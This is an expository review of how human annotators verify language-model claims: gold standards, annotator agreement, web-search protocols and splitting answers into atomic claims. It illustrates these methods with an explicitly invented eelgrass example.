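# Verifying language model claims that exceed human annotators' knowledge

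## What does it mean for a claim to exceed its annotator's knowledge?

Factuality evaluation measures how much of a language model's output is correct. Researchers measure this because models write fluently whether or not they are right, so the style of an answer gives a reader little help in deciding which parts to trust. Most factuality tests depend at some point on human annotators, who read statements from model answers and record whether each one is correct. These annotators may be crowdworkers, professional raters, or specialists with a research record in the subject.

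This works as long as the annotator is better placed than the model to find out what is true. That seems a fair assumption for a short biography of a well-known person. It is much less safe for a deep research report, the long, cited document that a search-using model writes to answer a research question. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that one such report may contain hundreds of claims and that a single claim can take hours to check.

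### From an answer to a score

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, describe each step of a typical procedure. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven models. A small language model then divided the 170 answers into 1,913 claims. A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that someone can label separately. For example, one answer to the question of whether an ambulance is free in Japan contained the claim that there is normally a fee for calling one.

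Three professional annotators separately judged every claim, using up to ten web pages that the researchers had gathered from vetted sites. They chose "Supported" if the evidence backed the claim at a stated date, "Refuted" if it contradicted the claim, and "NotEnoughInfo" if it did neither. The ambulance claim was labelled Refuted because one page stated that users currently pay nothing. A fixed rule then merged the three judgements. Supported or Refuted overrode NotEnoughInfo, and a majority settled any disagreement between Supported and Refuted. The merged label is the gold label, and the gold labels together form the gold standard.

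Researchers use a gold standard in two ways. They can score the model that wrote the answers, most simply by its factual precision:

factual precision = number of supported claims ÷ number of claims checked

Or they can score a verifier, an automatic system that labels claims itself. A verifier that calls the ambulance claim Supported loses a mark.

Hooge, Niehorster and colleagues (2017), in *Is human classification by experienced untrained observers a gold standard*, a study of eye-tracking data, adopt Versi's definition of a gold standard as "merely the best available test". They note that when researchers treat it as perfect, every departure from the human label counts as the machine's mistake. That does little harm when the label is the price of an ambulance, but more when the machine has found a relevant paper and the annotator has not.

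### Three ways to exceed an annotator

A claim exceeds its annotator's knowledge when that person, with the time and tools available, cannot work out whether it is true. This can happen because the source is obscure, because the research is specialised, or because the conclusion takes expert reasoning that no single page contains. Suppose someone asks a model why eelgrass, a plant that forms meadows on shallow seabeds, has vanished from a place called Harle Bay. (The bay, the survey and the answer are all invented.) The model replies:

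> The harbour board's 1931 survey recorded eelgrass across the whole inner bay. Eelgrass that grows in cloudy water stores less sugar in its roots and so survives heatwaves less well. The bay lost its meadow mainly because dredging clouded the water, not because the sea warmed.

The survey claim is easy to understand, and anyone with the 1931 chart could label it in a minute. But if the only copy sits unscanned in a county record office, the annotator needs that document or a trustworthy transcription, and knowledge of marine biology can't replace either. A search that returns nothing also doesn't show whether the survey exists or the model made it up.

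The papers relevant to the heatwave claim may all be online and easy to find, but the annotator needs enough training to judge whether a result from plants in tanks carries over to a real seabed, whether the researchers measured the right kind of sugar, and whether later experiments limited the finding. A general scientific education may not be enough. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that a PhD-level annotator who worked on training language models by reinforcement learning was often slower and less accurate on a report about retrieval (how models use documents they look up), even though an outsider would probably put both topics in the same field.

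No page states the dredging claim. To judge it, an annotator would have to compare the dredging records with the temperature records and the dates of the losses, then look for nearby bays that warmed as much but had no dredging. Disease or farm runoff might explain the losses just as well, and an annotator who has never heard of eelgrass disease will not think to search for it. The annotator is then doing a small piece of research, and the label is its conclusion. Two competent ecologists could do this work carefully and still disagree about whether "mainly" is justified.

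Some evidence suggests that such conclusions deserve separate treatment. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, tested an AI system that analyses datasets, searches the literature and writes scientific reports. Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. They could reproduce 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and confirm 82.1% of those based on the literature. Synthesis statements interpret the data analysis and literature together, and the scientists judged only 57.9% of these to be accurate. The size of the gap is quite uncertain, because the percentages imply that there were only 19 synthesis statements and the company that makes the system ran the test. The reason for the gap is also unclear, because the scientists could answer only "Supported" or "Refuted". A low figure could mean that the system reasons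 badly, that its reasoning is hard to check, or both.

Making the model label its own inferences helps in part. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt required each tool to label every statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles. The model can mislabel statements, but if the labels are right, an annotator knows which statements not to look for in any single article.

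Whether a claim is too hard depends on who is judging it. The county archivist could settle the survey claim quickly but might have no idea about the heatwave claim. The annotation guidelines in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) similarly list the evaluator's ability, the difficulty of the source and the difficulty of the statement as obstacles to a factual judgement, and add that these obstacles depend on one another.

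Annotators sometimes judge claims that exceed their knowledge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports how 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist accepted a criticism as correct but added, "I am not an expert on the analysis of these data". Without that comment, the label would look the same as one from a scientist who had rerun the analysis.

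### True, supported by a source, supported by the literature

Whether the dredging claim is true depends on what happened in the bay, even if nobody ever wrote about it. Annotators rarely have access to such facts, but they can usually judge whether a claim is supported, in either a weaker or a stronger sense.

The weaker form requires only that some source back the claim. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives a standard definition, in which a claim counts as supported if at least one passage in a chosen collection, such as Wikipedia or a set of search results, undebatably supports it. The definition does not require the annotator to look for another passage that contradicts the first. *OpenFActScore* (2025) states the assumption that makes this reasonable, which is that information in the collection does not conflict. That assumption may nearly hold for dates of birth in an encyclopedia, but it plainly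 does not hold for research literature.

A true claim can fail this test because the collection is incomplete. *FActScore* (2023) scored model-written biographies against Wikipedia and checked 30 of the unsupported claims against other web sources, which supported three. In *FactBench* (2024), researchers manually examined claims that their automatic checker had left undecided and found that, on average across four models, 57% were factual. Neither figure is a general rate, because one describes biographies and the other describes answers to real users' varied requests, but both are reasons not to assume that an unsupported claim is false.

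The opposite error is accepting a false claim. Huang and colleagues give the example of a report's claim that some researchers were proposing specialised reward models, which are systems trained to predict human preferences, to judge long texts. A sentence in the cited paper attributed such a proposal to an earlier work. An automatic verifier found that sentence and returned "Supported". A human expert checked the earlier work, found that it used existing language models as judges and trained no reward model, and labelled the claim "Contradictory".

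A stricter requirement is that the literature as a whole supports the claim. Huang and colleagues call a sentence "Supported" only if at least one source backs every factual part of it and no equally or more credible source contradicts any part. They applied this standard to some existing labels in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with evidence from paper abstracts. SciFact labeled "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as "true". The abstract behind that label reported no convincing link between common variants of the CHEK2 gene and the disease, but it also mentioned a rare mutation found in 0.7% of patients and 0.4% of healthy controls. Other research treats harmful variants of the gene as raising risk. The claim was therefore false because it covered the whole gene, although someone reading the abstract quickly could easily have accepted it.

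The two forms of support can also diverge over time. Another SciFact claim is that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Research from 2011 supports this, but newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. Because that is a broader outcome than serious cardiovascular events, an annotator must now decide how far the newer studies bear on the claim as worded.

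The stricter standard is better for research claims, but meeting it takes a lot of work. To confirm that no credible source disagrees, an annotator has to search widely and then trust that the search missed nothing. The annotator also has to weigh the sources. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that a literature synthesis distinguish results that others have reproduced from results that rest on a single laboratory, but the cited paper often doesn't show which kind a result is. Even if the search were perfect, the literature might not address the claim or might be wrong.

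### Why agreement is not accuracy

Researchers commonly defend their gold labels by showing that annotators agree. In an audit for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people independently labelled the same claims and agreed on 78% to 84% of them, depending on what they were judging. Researchers often also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa is (p − e) ÷ (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In this audit, kappa ranged from .50 to .64.

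Neither number indicates which labels are right. Suppose three annotators choose between two labels and each is right on 80% of claims. If their mistakes are independent, any two of them will agree on 68% of claims, and a majority vote will be right on about 90%. If they all make mistakes on the same claims, they will agree every time, but the majority vote will be right on only 80%.

Low agreement between annotators is more informative than high agreement because it limits how accurate they can be, while high agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy. When two annotators give different labels, at most one of them is right, so a pair that agrees on 78% of claims can average at most 89% accuracy.

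How much this matters depends on how independent annotators are. *The gene normalization task in BioCreative III*, which combined the outputs of competing text-mining systems by a method close to majority voting, argues that independence is seldom strict but often close enough for such methods to work. There are reasons to doubt this for claims at the edge of people's knowledge. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues saw second annotators with slightly mismatched expertise defer to the first, which raised agreement without improving the labels. Tone may also sway annotators in the same direction. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites evidence that an assertive answer can skew how many factual errors people perceive in it. Three people who type the heatwave claim into the same search engine will probably read the same abstract.

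It also matters what the annotators agreed about. Niwa and colleagues had two more people relabel 50 claims, giving them the same passage the original annotators had used for each claim, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of the claims. This is good evidence that people read a given passage the same way, but not that it was the right passage to read. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of medical question answering, has a larger gap of this kind. Its raters agreed about the systems' outputs, but nobody formally measured agreement on the gold answers, and outside raters found defects in those at a rate of 61–64%.

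### Known-answer items

Measuring accuracy requires a right answer from outside the panel of annotators, and in some fields nobody has one. *Voting for Image Scoring and Assessment (VISA)* explains that when doctors score disease activity from endoscopy videos, accuracy "cannot be calculated" because there is no standard beyond the human readers, so only forms of consensus can be measured.

For factual claims, researchers can partly get around this by secretly mixing in claims whose correct labels they already have and counting how many of these the annotator gets right. Medical journals tested peer reviewers in a similar way long before language models. *The Peer Review Process* recounts how Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper in 1998 and found that no reviewer spotted more than five.

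Huang and colleagues filled a quarter of each batch with items whose answers they already knew. They made most of these by inserting an error into a real sentence from a model-written report. In one sentence, for instance, they swapped the papers credited with two findings about antibiotic resistance in soil, and in another they changed a rate of roughly one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. For the correct items, they chose narrow claims with explicit citations and checked each against its source. They later showed the experts how they had built the items, and the experts confirmed 99.3% of the intended labels. On these items, specialists working alone in their own fields were right 60.8% of the time.

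Attention checks only catch annotators who are not reading. An annotator can read the heatwave claim carefully and still get it wrong. *Play Favorites* (2025) measured accuracy separately, against labels from a team of experts, even though its annotators averaged over 97% on attention checks.

A single accuracy figure on known-answer items also depends heavily on the mix of correct claims and planted errors. Of the 143 items in the DeepFact test set, 120 contained planted errors, so an annotator who rejected everything would have scored 84% and one who accepted everything 16%. Separate figures for planted errors and correct claims would be more informative.

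A deeper limitation is that researchers can only plant claims when they are sure whether those claims are true. They could alter the date of the Harle Bay survey, or reverse the heatwave finding, and know that the new sentence was wrong. They could also change "mainly because of dredging" to "only because of dredging" and see who noticed the exaggeration. But they could not use the original dredging claim as a known-answer item until somebody had established what killed the eelgrass.

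## How do annotators check a claim by searching the web?

Known-answer items show how well annotators work, but most claims in a dataset have no known answer, so someone has to look for evidence, usually by searching the web. Researchers decide beforehand which sites count, who writes the query, how many pages the annotator reads and when to stop, and any of these decisions can change the label. For instance, an annotator would probably have labeled the false claim about the ambulance fee NotEnoughInfo if the search had returned ten pages about hospital bills.

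### One protocol from start to finish

Niwa and colleagues call their dataset JSFactCheckBench, and they describe its search procedure in enough detail to follow each step.

Annotators start by establishing the date for which they are judging the claim, because the answers to 46% of their questions can change over time, such as whether a headset has a particular app. Each label applies to the day the researchers collected the evidence (15 February 2026 for the ambulance claim), unless the claim specifies another date. Without a date, a later reader could not tell whether the annotator had made a mistake or the facts had changed.

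Before running any searches, the researchers fixed a list of 1,397 permitted domains. It covers the domains reserved for Japanese government bodies, universities and registered organisations, 73 members of the national newspaper association, 1,029 companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and 322 sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites at least twice on pages about politics, incidents, disasters and elections. (Some domains belong to more than one group.) The researchers added the last two groups after a pilot in which annotators kept needing sources that the others did not cover. They left out blogs because it is often unclear who wrote them or is responsible for them. They also left out two fact-checking sites, because these may already have published a verdict on the same rumour. An annotator could copy that verdict without checking the claim, and a verifier could later find the same page and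 copy it too.

A small language model then wrote one keyword query per claim. One example in its instructions paired the claim that the 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake had a magnitude of 7.6 with a query containing the year, the earthquake's name and the word "magnitude". The query left out the number, which is sensible because searching for "7.6" would favour pages that repeat the claim. The researchers sent each query to Google, took the top 30 results, removed everything outside the permitted domains and kept up to ten pages. They also removed all PDF files, because documents of several dozen pages would have made the work too expensive.

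The three annotators received the same pages. Each read them in the order given, stopped as soon as the claim could be decided, and recorded the page, the passage and the time. They could not follow links to other pages or use anything behind a login or a paywall.

Annotators followed a special rule for claims that something has not happened, such as the claim that the Japan Meteorological Agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. If none of the pages mentioned such an announcement, they chose Supported and recorded no page. Some rule like this seems hard to avoid, since agencies don't usually report what they have not announced. But "Supported" here means only that one query found no counterexample, which is much weaker evidence than a page that states the fact.

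Finally, the researchers merged the three judgements. Supported and Refuted both override NotEnoughInfo, so one annotator who finds a passage overrules two who find nothing. The researchers' reason is that the first annotator has evidence, and it is easier to miss a passage than to invent one. But the other two annotators then no longer protect the label against a misreading. If each annotator has an independent 5% chance of seeing support in pages that neither support nor refute the claim, there is about a 14% chance that at least one of the three will do so, but less than a 1% chance that a majority will. The rules settled 98% of the factuality labels, and two further annotators discussed the rest.

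Checking a claim this way cost about $7.50, or $2.50 for each annotator's judgement. A judgement took three minutes on average, including the time to read the question, the model's whole answer and the web pages. Three minutes is enough to check a claim about ambulance fees, but a single claim in a deep research report can take hours.

### Did the search find the right pages?

The annotators cited 667 of the 10,011 different pages that the searches returned, or 6.7%. Many of the uncited pages may also have been useful, because annotators stopped at the first page that settled a claim and cited nothing for claims they labelled NotEnoughInfo.

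The NotEnoughInfo labels are a better reason to worry about the search. They make up 29% of the dataset, even though all but two of the 1,913 claims had at least one page to read. For some claims with this label, the permitted sites may have lacked the evidence, and for others a different query might have found it. The protocol has no second query, so it's impossible to tell from the labels which happened.

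The 94% agreement in the relabelling check doesn't show how well annotators search either, because the relabellers were given the chosen passage. Even as a test of reading, the check covered only 50 claims, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. For language models, at least, picking the page is a large part of the difficulty. Six models scored between 0.691 and 0.770, where 1 is perfect, when Niwa and colleagues gave them the deciding passage, but between 0.458 and 0.705 when they had to work from all the candidate pages. People may cope better, but the relabelling check didn't test this.

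A stronger check would give new annotators only the claim and have them start again from the search.

### Questions instead of a single query

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, used a process much closer to this. Their 4,568 claims come from the articles of 50 fact-checking organisations, not from language models. An annotator read the article, turned its reasoning into questions, and answered each one from a web page. The annotator could use documents the article linked to or search for pages published before the claim, but could not cite the article itself. A second annotator, who saw only the claim, the questions and the answers, then gave a verdict and a written justification. If this verdict differed from the first annotator's, new annotators repeated both steps. If the verdicts still differed, the researchers discarded the claim.

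To measure agreement, a second set of annotators redid the questions and answers for 100 AVeriTeC claims. Kappa was 0.619. This version of kappa treats all four labels as equally likely by chance, so the score corresponds to raw agreement of about 71%. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 94% for JSFactCheckBench, because the claims differ and AVeriTeC has an extra label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Still, one would expect some drop, since people who search separately can find different evidence.

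Two annotators can also find different evidence and reach the same verdict. For one claim about alcohol in South Africa, one annotator asked where the country ranked (ninth of 53 African countries), while another asked how much the average person drinks (7.1 litres). Such agreement supports the verdict more strongly than agreement based on a shared passage, because the annotators relied on different evidence.

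Writing questions also seems to improve the search itself. The researchers examined 20 claims closely. Searching Google for the claim and some machine-written questions returned useful evidence for only nine of them, while searching with the annotators' own questions would have found the right evidence for 16. The sample is tiny, and the model that wrote the questions was weak by current standards. Still, the result suggests that JSFactCheckBench, which used one machine-written query per claim, may have missed evidence that a thoughtful person would have found.

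AVeriTeC's annotators had a great advantage because a professional had already investigated each claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discuss the claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks. Evidence against it is very hard to find without knowing the reasoning behind the claim, which is that making the vaccines requires a chemical extracted from sharks. A fact-checking article explains this reasoning, but a claim that a model has just written usually has no such article, so the annotator must guess which questions to ask.

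The date limit stops annotators from copying later verdicts, but it also rules out better evidence that appeared later. It doesn't work perfectly, since Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong, and about 6% of the answers in one part of the dataset came from fact-checking sites despite the limit. Within the date limit, annotators could use almost the whole web. The researchers flagged sites known for misinformation but did not block them, because showing that a claim began on such a site can be useful, and 85 answers rely on a flagged source. Searches this broad are also hard to repeat because search results change. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), the dataset's creators later released roughly 1,000 stored web articles per claim so that people could test verifiers offline.

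### One encyclopedia, or two websites that agree

A much narrower search is cheaper. For *FActScore*, freelancers checked model-written biographies against English Wikipedia only. This cost $4 per biography, or about 10 to 15 cents per fact, since the biographies contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the model. When two freelancers labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts. Checking was easier because the freelancers knew where to look and the researchers had chosen only people with a Wikipedia page.

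The researchers examined 30 "Not-supported" labels by hand, and the results show the drawbacks of limiting annotators to Wikipedia. For 13 of these labels, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. Another seven were based on Wikipedia not mentioning the claim. For example, one model wrote that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film "Cleopatra", but neither her page nor the film's page mentioned the other. This is decent evidence against the claim, because an encyclopedia would probably list a film role. A similar omission would not be evidence against a claim about a harbour board's survey of eelgrass. Three more labels were wrong, typically because the annotator had read only the subject's own page. Zamfir Arbore did work for the newspaper Românul, for example, but only the newspaper's page mentions it.

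Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used the open web but required two people to reach the same answer. Their benchmark, SimpleQA, contains 4,326 short questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. One annotator wrote each question and its answer, and linked to a page supporting the answer. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept the question only if the answers matched and their sources came from at least two different websites.

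The researchers then had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the finished questions, and 94.4% of those answers matched the existing ones. Half of the 56 mismatches were errors by the automatic grader or the third trainer, who in six cases contradicted the source they cited. The other 28 were caused by real problems with the question or its answer, so the researchers estimate an error rate of about 3%. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

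This tests the search properly because the third trainer had to find the answer independently. But the 3% applies only to questions that had already been filtered. The trainers chose questions with a single answer that wouldn't change, and the researchers discarded those on which two searchers disagreed. A model's claims aren't filtered this way. It is also unclear how much the second website adds. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, and a second site that copied its date from Wikipedia would satisfy the rule without independently confirming the date.

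In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) rechecked the SimpleQA dataset and found wrong answers and dead links. They looked for conflicts between sources using the original links and a group of language models that could search the web. They corrected what they could, but removed 145 of the 1,218 questions left at that stage (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. This 12% is not an estimate of SimpleQA's error rate, because they had deliberately kept questions that leading models got wrong, and questions with faulty answers are likely to be among those.

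Haas and colleagues had earlier removed 809 questions because the websites cited for them restrict how AI companies use their pages. There is good reason to respect those restrictions, but they note that the answer to a niche question may exist on only a few websites. A rule like this can therefore remove the claims that depend on an obscure source.

### When searching misleads the searcher

An annotator who searches the web may do worse than one who doesn't. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested the effect of searching in five experiments on members of the American public, published in Nature as *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). They showed people recent news articles and encouraged or required some of them to search online before judging whether each article was true. They took the most common verdict among professional fact-checkers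 as the right answer for each article. In every experiment, searching made people more likely to call a false or misleading article true.

| Experiment | Design | People recruited | Ratings of false articles | Rise in share rated "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers compared with non-searchers, within 48 hours of publication | 3,006 | 2,275 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | 4,252 | 2,020 | 7.1 points |
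| 3 | As in 2, but three to six months after publication | 4,042 | 1,964 | 6.6 points |
| 4 | Same people before and after searching, articles on COVID-19 | 1,130 | 772 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | Searchers compared with non-searchers, with Google results recorded | 1,677 | 1,485 | 10.7 points |

The rise of 5.7 percentage points in the first experiment means that about a fifth more people believed the false articles. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false".

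A likely explanation, from the fifth experiment, is that people who copy their search terms from a false article find more unreliable sites. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches that used this phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so a search for it mostly returns pages by people who already believe the story. Searching increased belief among people whose results included a good share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not assign the search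 results at random.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 points in the fifth, with smaller or uncertain effects in the other three. Part of the effect may therefore be a general shift towards rating articles "true". Because most checkable claims in a model's answer are correct, an annotator with this bias could be more accurate overall but miss more of the errors they are there to find.

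By contrast, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people who watched misleading videos found them less credible after searching the internet. The average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. However, the participants were already sceptical, and plenty of reliable material on the subject was available online.

None of these people were trained annotators, and nobody had limited them to vetted sites. A list like the one for JSFactCheckBench would keep out most of the sites that seem to have misled Aslett and colleagues' participants, but it would not fix a badly worded query. An annotator who searches for whether eelgrass "stores less sugar in its roots" may find pages that repeat the phrase and miss the papers that measure "carbohydrate reserves in rhizomes".

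AI tools could help or hurt here. The models that Haas and colleagues used presumably found conflicts that people had missed, but the study did not measure whether the reviewers made better decisions with them. If the models shared a mistake with the original links, the reviewers would see no conflict. Similarly, if AI-written pages put a model's error on two websites, an annotator following SimpleQA's rule could mistake them for independent confirmation.

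### Which claims can a search settle?

Searching the web helps most with claims that rest on an obscure source, one of the three kinds of claim that can exceed an annotator's knowledge. The annotator can read the answer if the source is online, free to read and on a permitted site, and the query finds it. The 1931 survey of Harle Bay is not online, since the only copy is in a record office. Even if the archivist scanned it, the scan would probably be a PDF, which JSFactCheckBench excludes. These limits matter because professional fact-checkers look for original documents first. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which fact-checkers consistently preferred official records, datasets and firsthand statements.

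For the claim about sugar and heatwaves, a search may be enough if a review article or a government agency states the conclusion plainly, as often happens with settled questions. If the result is new or disputed, the annotator needs an expert. A journalist can call a marine biologist, and Hüsünbeyi and colleagues list expert testimony among the six kinds of evidence that fact-checking articles use. But an annotator who may only read web pages can find the biologist's answer only if it is already online.

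Search can settle a claim that depends on reasoning if the reasoning is short. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example of a claim that half of a group had been vaccinated by 1 February. If a source puts the figure at 33% on 31 January, an annotator can safely call the claim unlikely. The dredging claim needs many more steps. Under AVeriTeC's procedure, one annotator might find a good source for each step, and a second could then check whether the answers justify "mainly because of dredging". But the second annotator would see only the questions that the first thought to ask. If the first never asked about disease, the evidence could look complete to both.

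## Does splitting an answer into small claims make it checkable?

One fact is much easier to search for than a whole paragraph, so many factuality tests split an answer into small claims before anyone checks it. Splitting can turn a difficult judgement into several simple lookups, but it can also remove the part of the answer that most needed checking.

### The procedure

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an "atomic" claim as a minimal fact that describes either a property of one thing or a relationship between things. A reader should be able to judge it without the surrounding text. In practice a language model usually does the splitting. The model that Niwa and colleagues used went through five steps:

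1. Split each sentence into claims that contain one proposition each.
2. Replace pronouns and incomplete names with whatever they refer to.
3. Restore any conditions of time, cause or comparison that the split removed.
4. Add background that the sentence takes for granted.
5. Check that each claim is concrete enough to be true or false, and revise it if not.

An annotator then labels each claim. Suppose the answer about Harle Bay also describes an experiment (again invented):

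Researchers grew eelgrass from the bay in tanks of clear and cloudy water. After six weeks, the roots of the eelgrass in cloudy water held 40% less sugar than those in clear water, so most of the cloudy-water eelgrass died when the researchers heated the water to 28°C.

Splitting the second sentence gives fragments such as "its roots held 40% less sugar" and "most of it died". The model then replaces "its" with "eelgrass from Harle Bay" and "they" with "the researchers". It restores the six weeks, the comparison with clear water and the causal link in "so". It adds that all this happened in tanks, and it drops "strikingly", which is an opinion. Four claims remain:

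- After six weeks in cloudy tanks, eelgrass from Harle Bay had 40% less sugar in its roots than eelgrass in clear tanks.
- The researchers then heated the tanks to 28°C.
- Most of the eelgrass in the cloudy tanks died at that temperature.
- It died because its roots held less sugar.

Imagine that the annotator finds the paper. It confirms the sugar measurement, the heating and the deaths, but it also reports that nearly as many plants died in the clear tanks. The annotator can't label the causal claim Supported, so three of the four claims pass:

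factual precision = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

Someone who knows nothing about seagrass could settle three of these claims by finding a few numbers in the paper. To judge the causal claim, though, the annotator has to realise that the clear tanks matter. Splitting the sentence therefore lets researchers give the first three claims to a generalist and save the specialist's time for the causal one. It also shows which part of the sentence is wrong. *CREDENCE* (2026), which tests a decomposition method, describes a real case from SciFact. A verifier reached the right verdict on a claim about the brain only after the system isolated the part about which way a group of neurons was changing.

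Deciding which claims to drop is hard. After the model's final check, Niwa and colleagues' annotators still found 175 claims (9%) that nobody could call true or false. In a pilot study for *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues found that annotators struggled to agree on which scientific claims were worth checking.

### One sentence, four scores

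The 75% depends on how the model happened to divide the sentence. Other divisions would give very different scores from the same paper and the same careful annotator:

| Division of the eelgrass sentence | Claims | Supported | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| The four claims above | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Ten smaller claims | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| The four claims without the causal one | 3 | 3 | 100% |

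The ten-claim version lists facts such as "the eelgrass came from Harle Bay" and "the difference in sugar was 40%" separately. Each adds a point without making the answer better. Finer splitting can also lower the score, as it would have here if the splitter had divided the mistaken part into more claims.

There is no natural point at which to stop splitting an answer into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags, which divides into one claim per state but could also yield "California exists". *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average biography yielded 20.2 claims with one method and 32.9 with another. If the second method had only divided the correct material further, leaving five false claims in both cases, factual precision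 would rise from 75% to 85%. People don't provide a fixed standard either. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT extracted different numbers of claims from 66 of 277 sentences.

Methods for splitting answers into claims also differ in what they leave out. Metropolitansky and Larson tested their own method, Claimify, and three from 2024 (VeriScore, SAFE and DnD) on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They measured how many of the extracted claims followed from the answer. For a sample of sentences, they also listed every detail and noted whether the claims included it.

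| Method | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details included | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore missed 44% of the checkable details, so a high score from it is weak evidence about almost half of what the answer asserted. DnD missed few, but about 3,000 of its claims did not follow from the answer, so an annotator would waste time checking things that were not in it. These results may be biased because Metropolitansky and Larson were testing their own method and used the same language model for the splitting and most of the grading. When they graded 80 claims themselves, they disagreed with the model about whether five of them followed from the answer.

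Claimify does well partly because it discards some sentences. It first removes uncheckable material, then looks for ambiguity, and then splits what remains into claims. If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, even with the surrounding text, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Annotators then don't have to guess at the meaning, but vague answers get checked less than precise ones.

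### Padding

Factual precision gives every claim the same weight, so an answer with one wrong claim about the ambulance fee and ten correct asides would score 91%. In Niwa and colleagues' dataset, only 25% of claims directly answered the question, while 65% were supplementary and 9% were irrelevant.

Among the claims in this dataset that annotators could settle, about 22% were false in both the direct and the supplementary groups, so including supplementary claims did not make the models look more accurate. But all six verifiers that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on direct claims, which an overall score would not have shown. Recording the importance of each claim, as their annotators did, seems well worth the small extra effort.

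Precision alone also rewards a model for saying very little. VeriScore deals with this by adding a measure of recall, which Abu Ahmad and colleagues applied to scientific paragraphs. They set a target, K, equal to the median number of claims that all the models' paragraphs contained:

recall = number of supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

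In their study, K was 19. A paragraph with five claims, all supported, would have 100% precision but only 26% recall, for an F1@K of 42%. A paragraph with 30 claims, 11 of them unsupported, would score 78%. The measure stops models from scoring well with short answers, but it encourages padding because any easy fact counts towards the target.

### What the pieces leave out

Extracting a claim from its sentence can remove a qualifier. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is just "John Smith supports government regulations", an annotator may find that he opposes healthcare regulations and mark the claim false.

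One experiment tested how often missing context changes the verdict on a claim. A model rewrote each claim to include the missing context, and an automatic web search checked both versions. With Google, the verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on how the claims were extracted. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since two wordings can return different pages. In a further 8% to 10% of cases, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short claim did not support the full one. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" could pass on evidence about a man who designs buildings, when the original sentence was about the architect of an immigration policy.

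*VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers to veterinary questions, reports a more reassuring result. A manual check of 120 passages found faults in how the system had split 11 of them. Correcting these faults changed the affected scores by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120 passages. Lost context may therefore have little effect on comparisons of average scores, though it still matters a great deal to someone who needs the right label for a particular claim.

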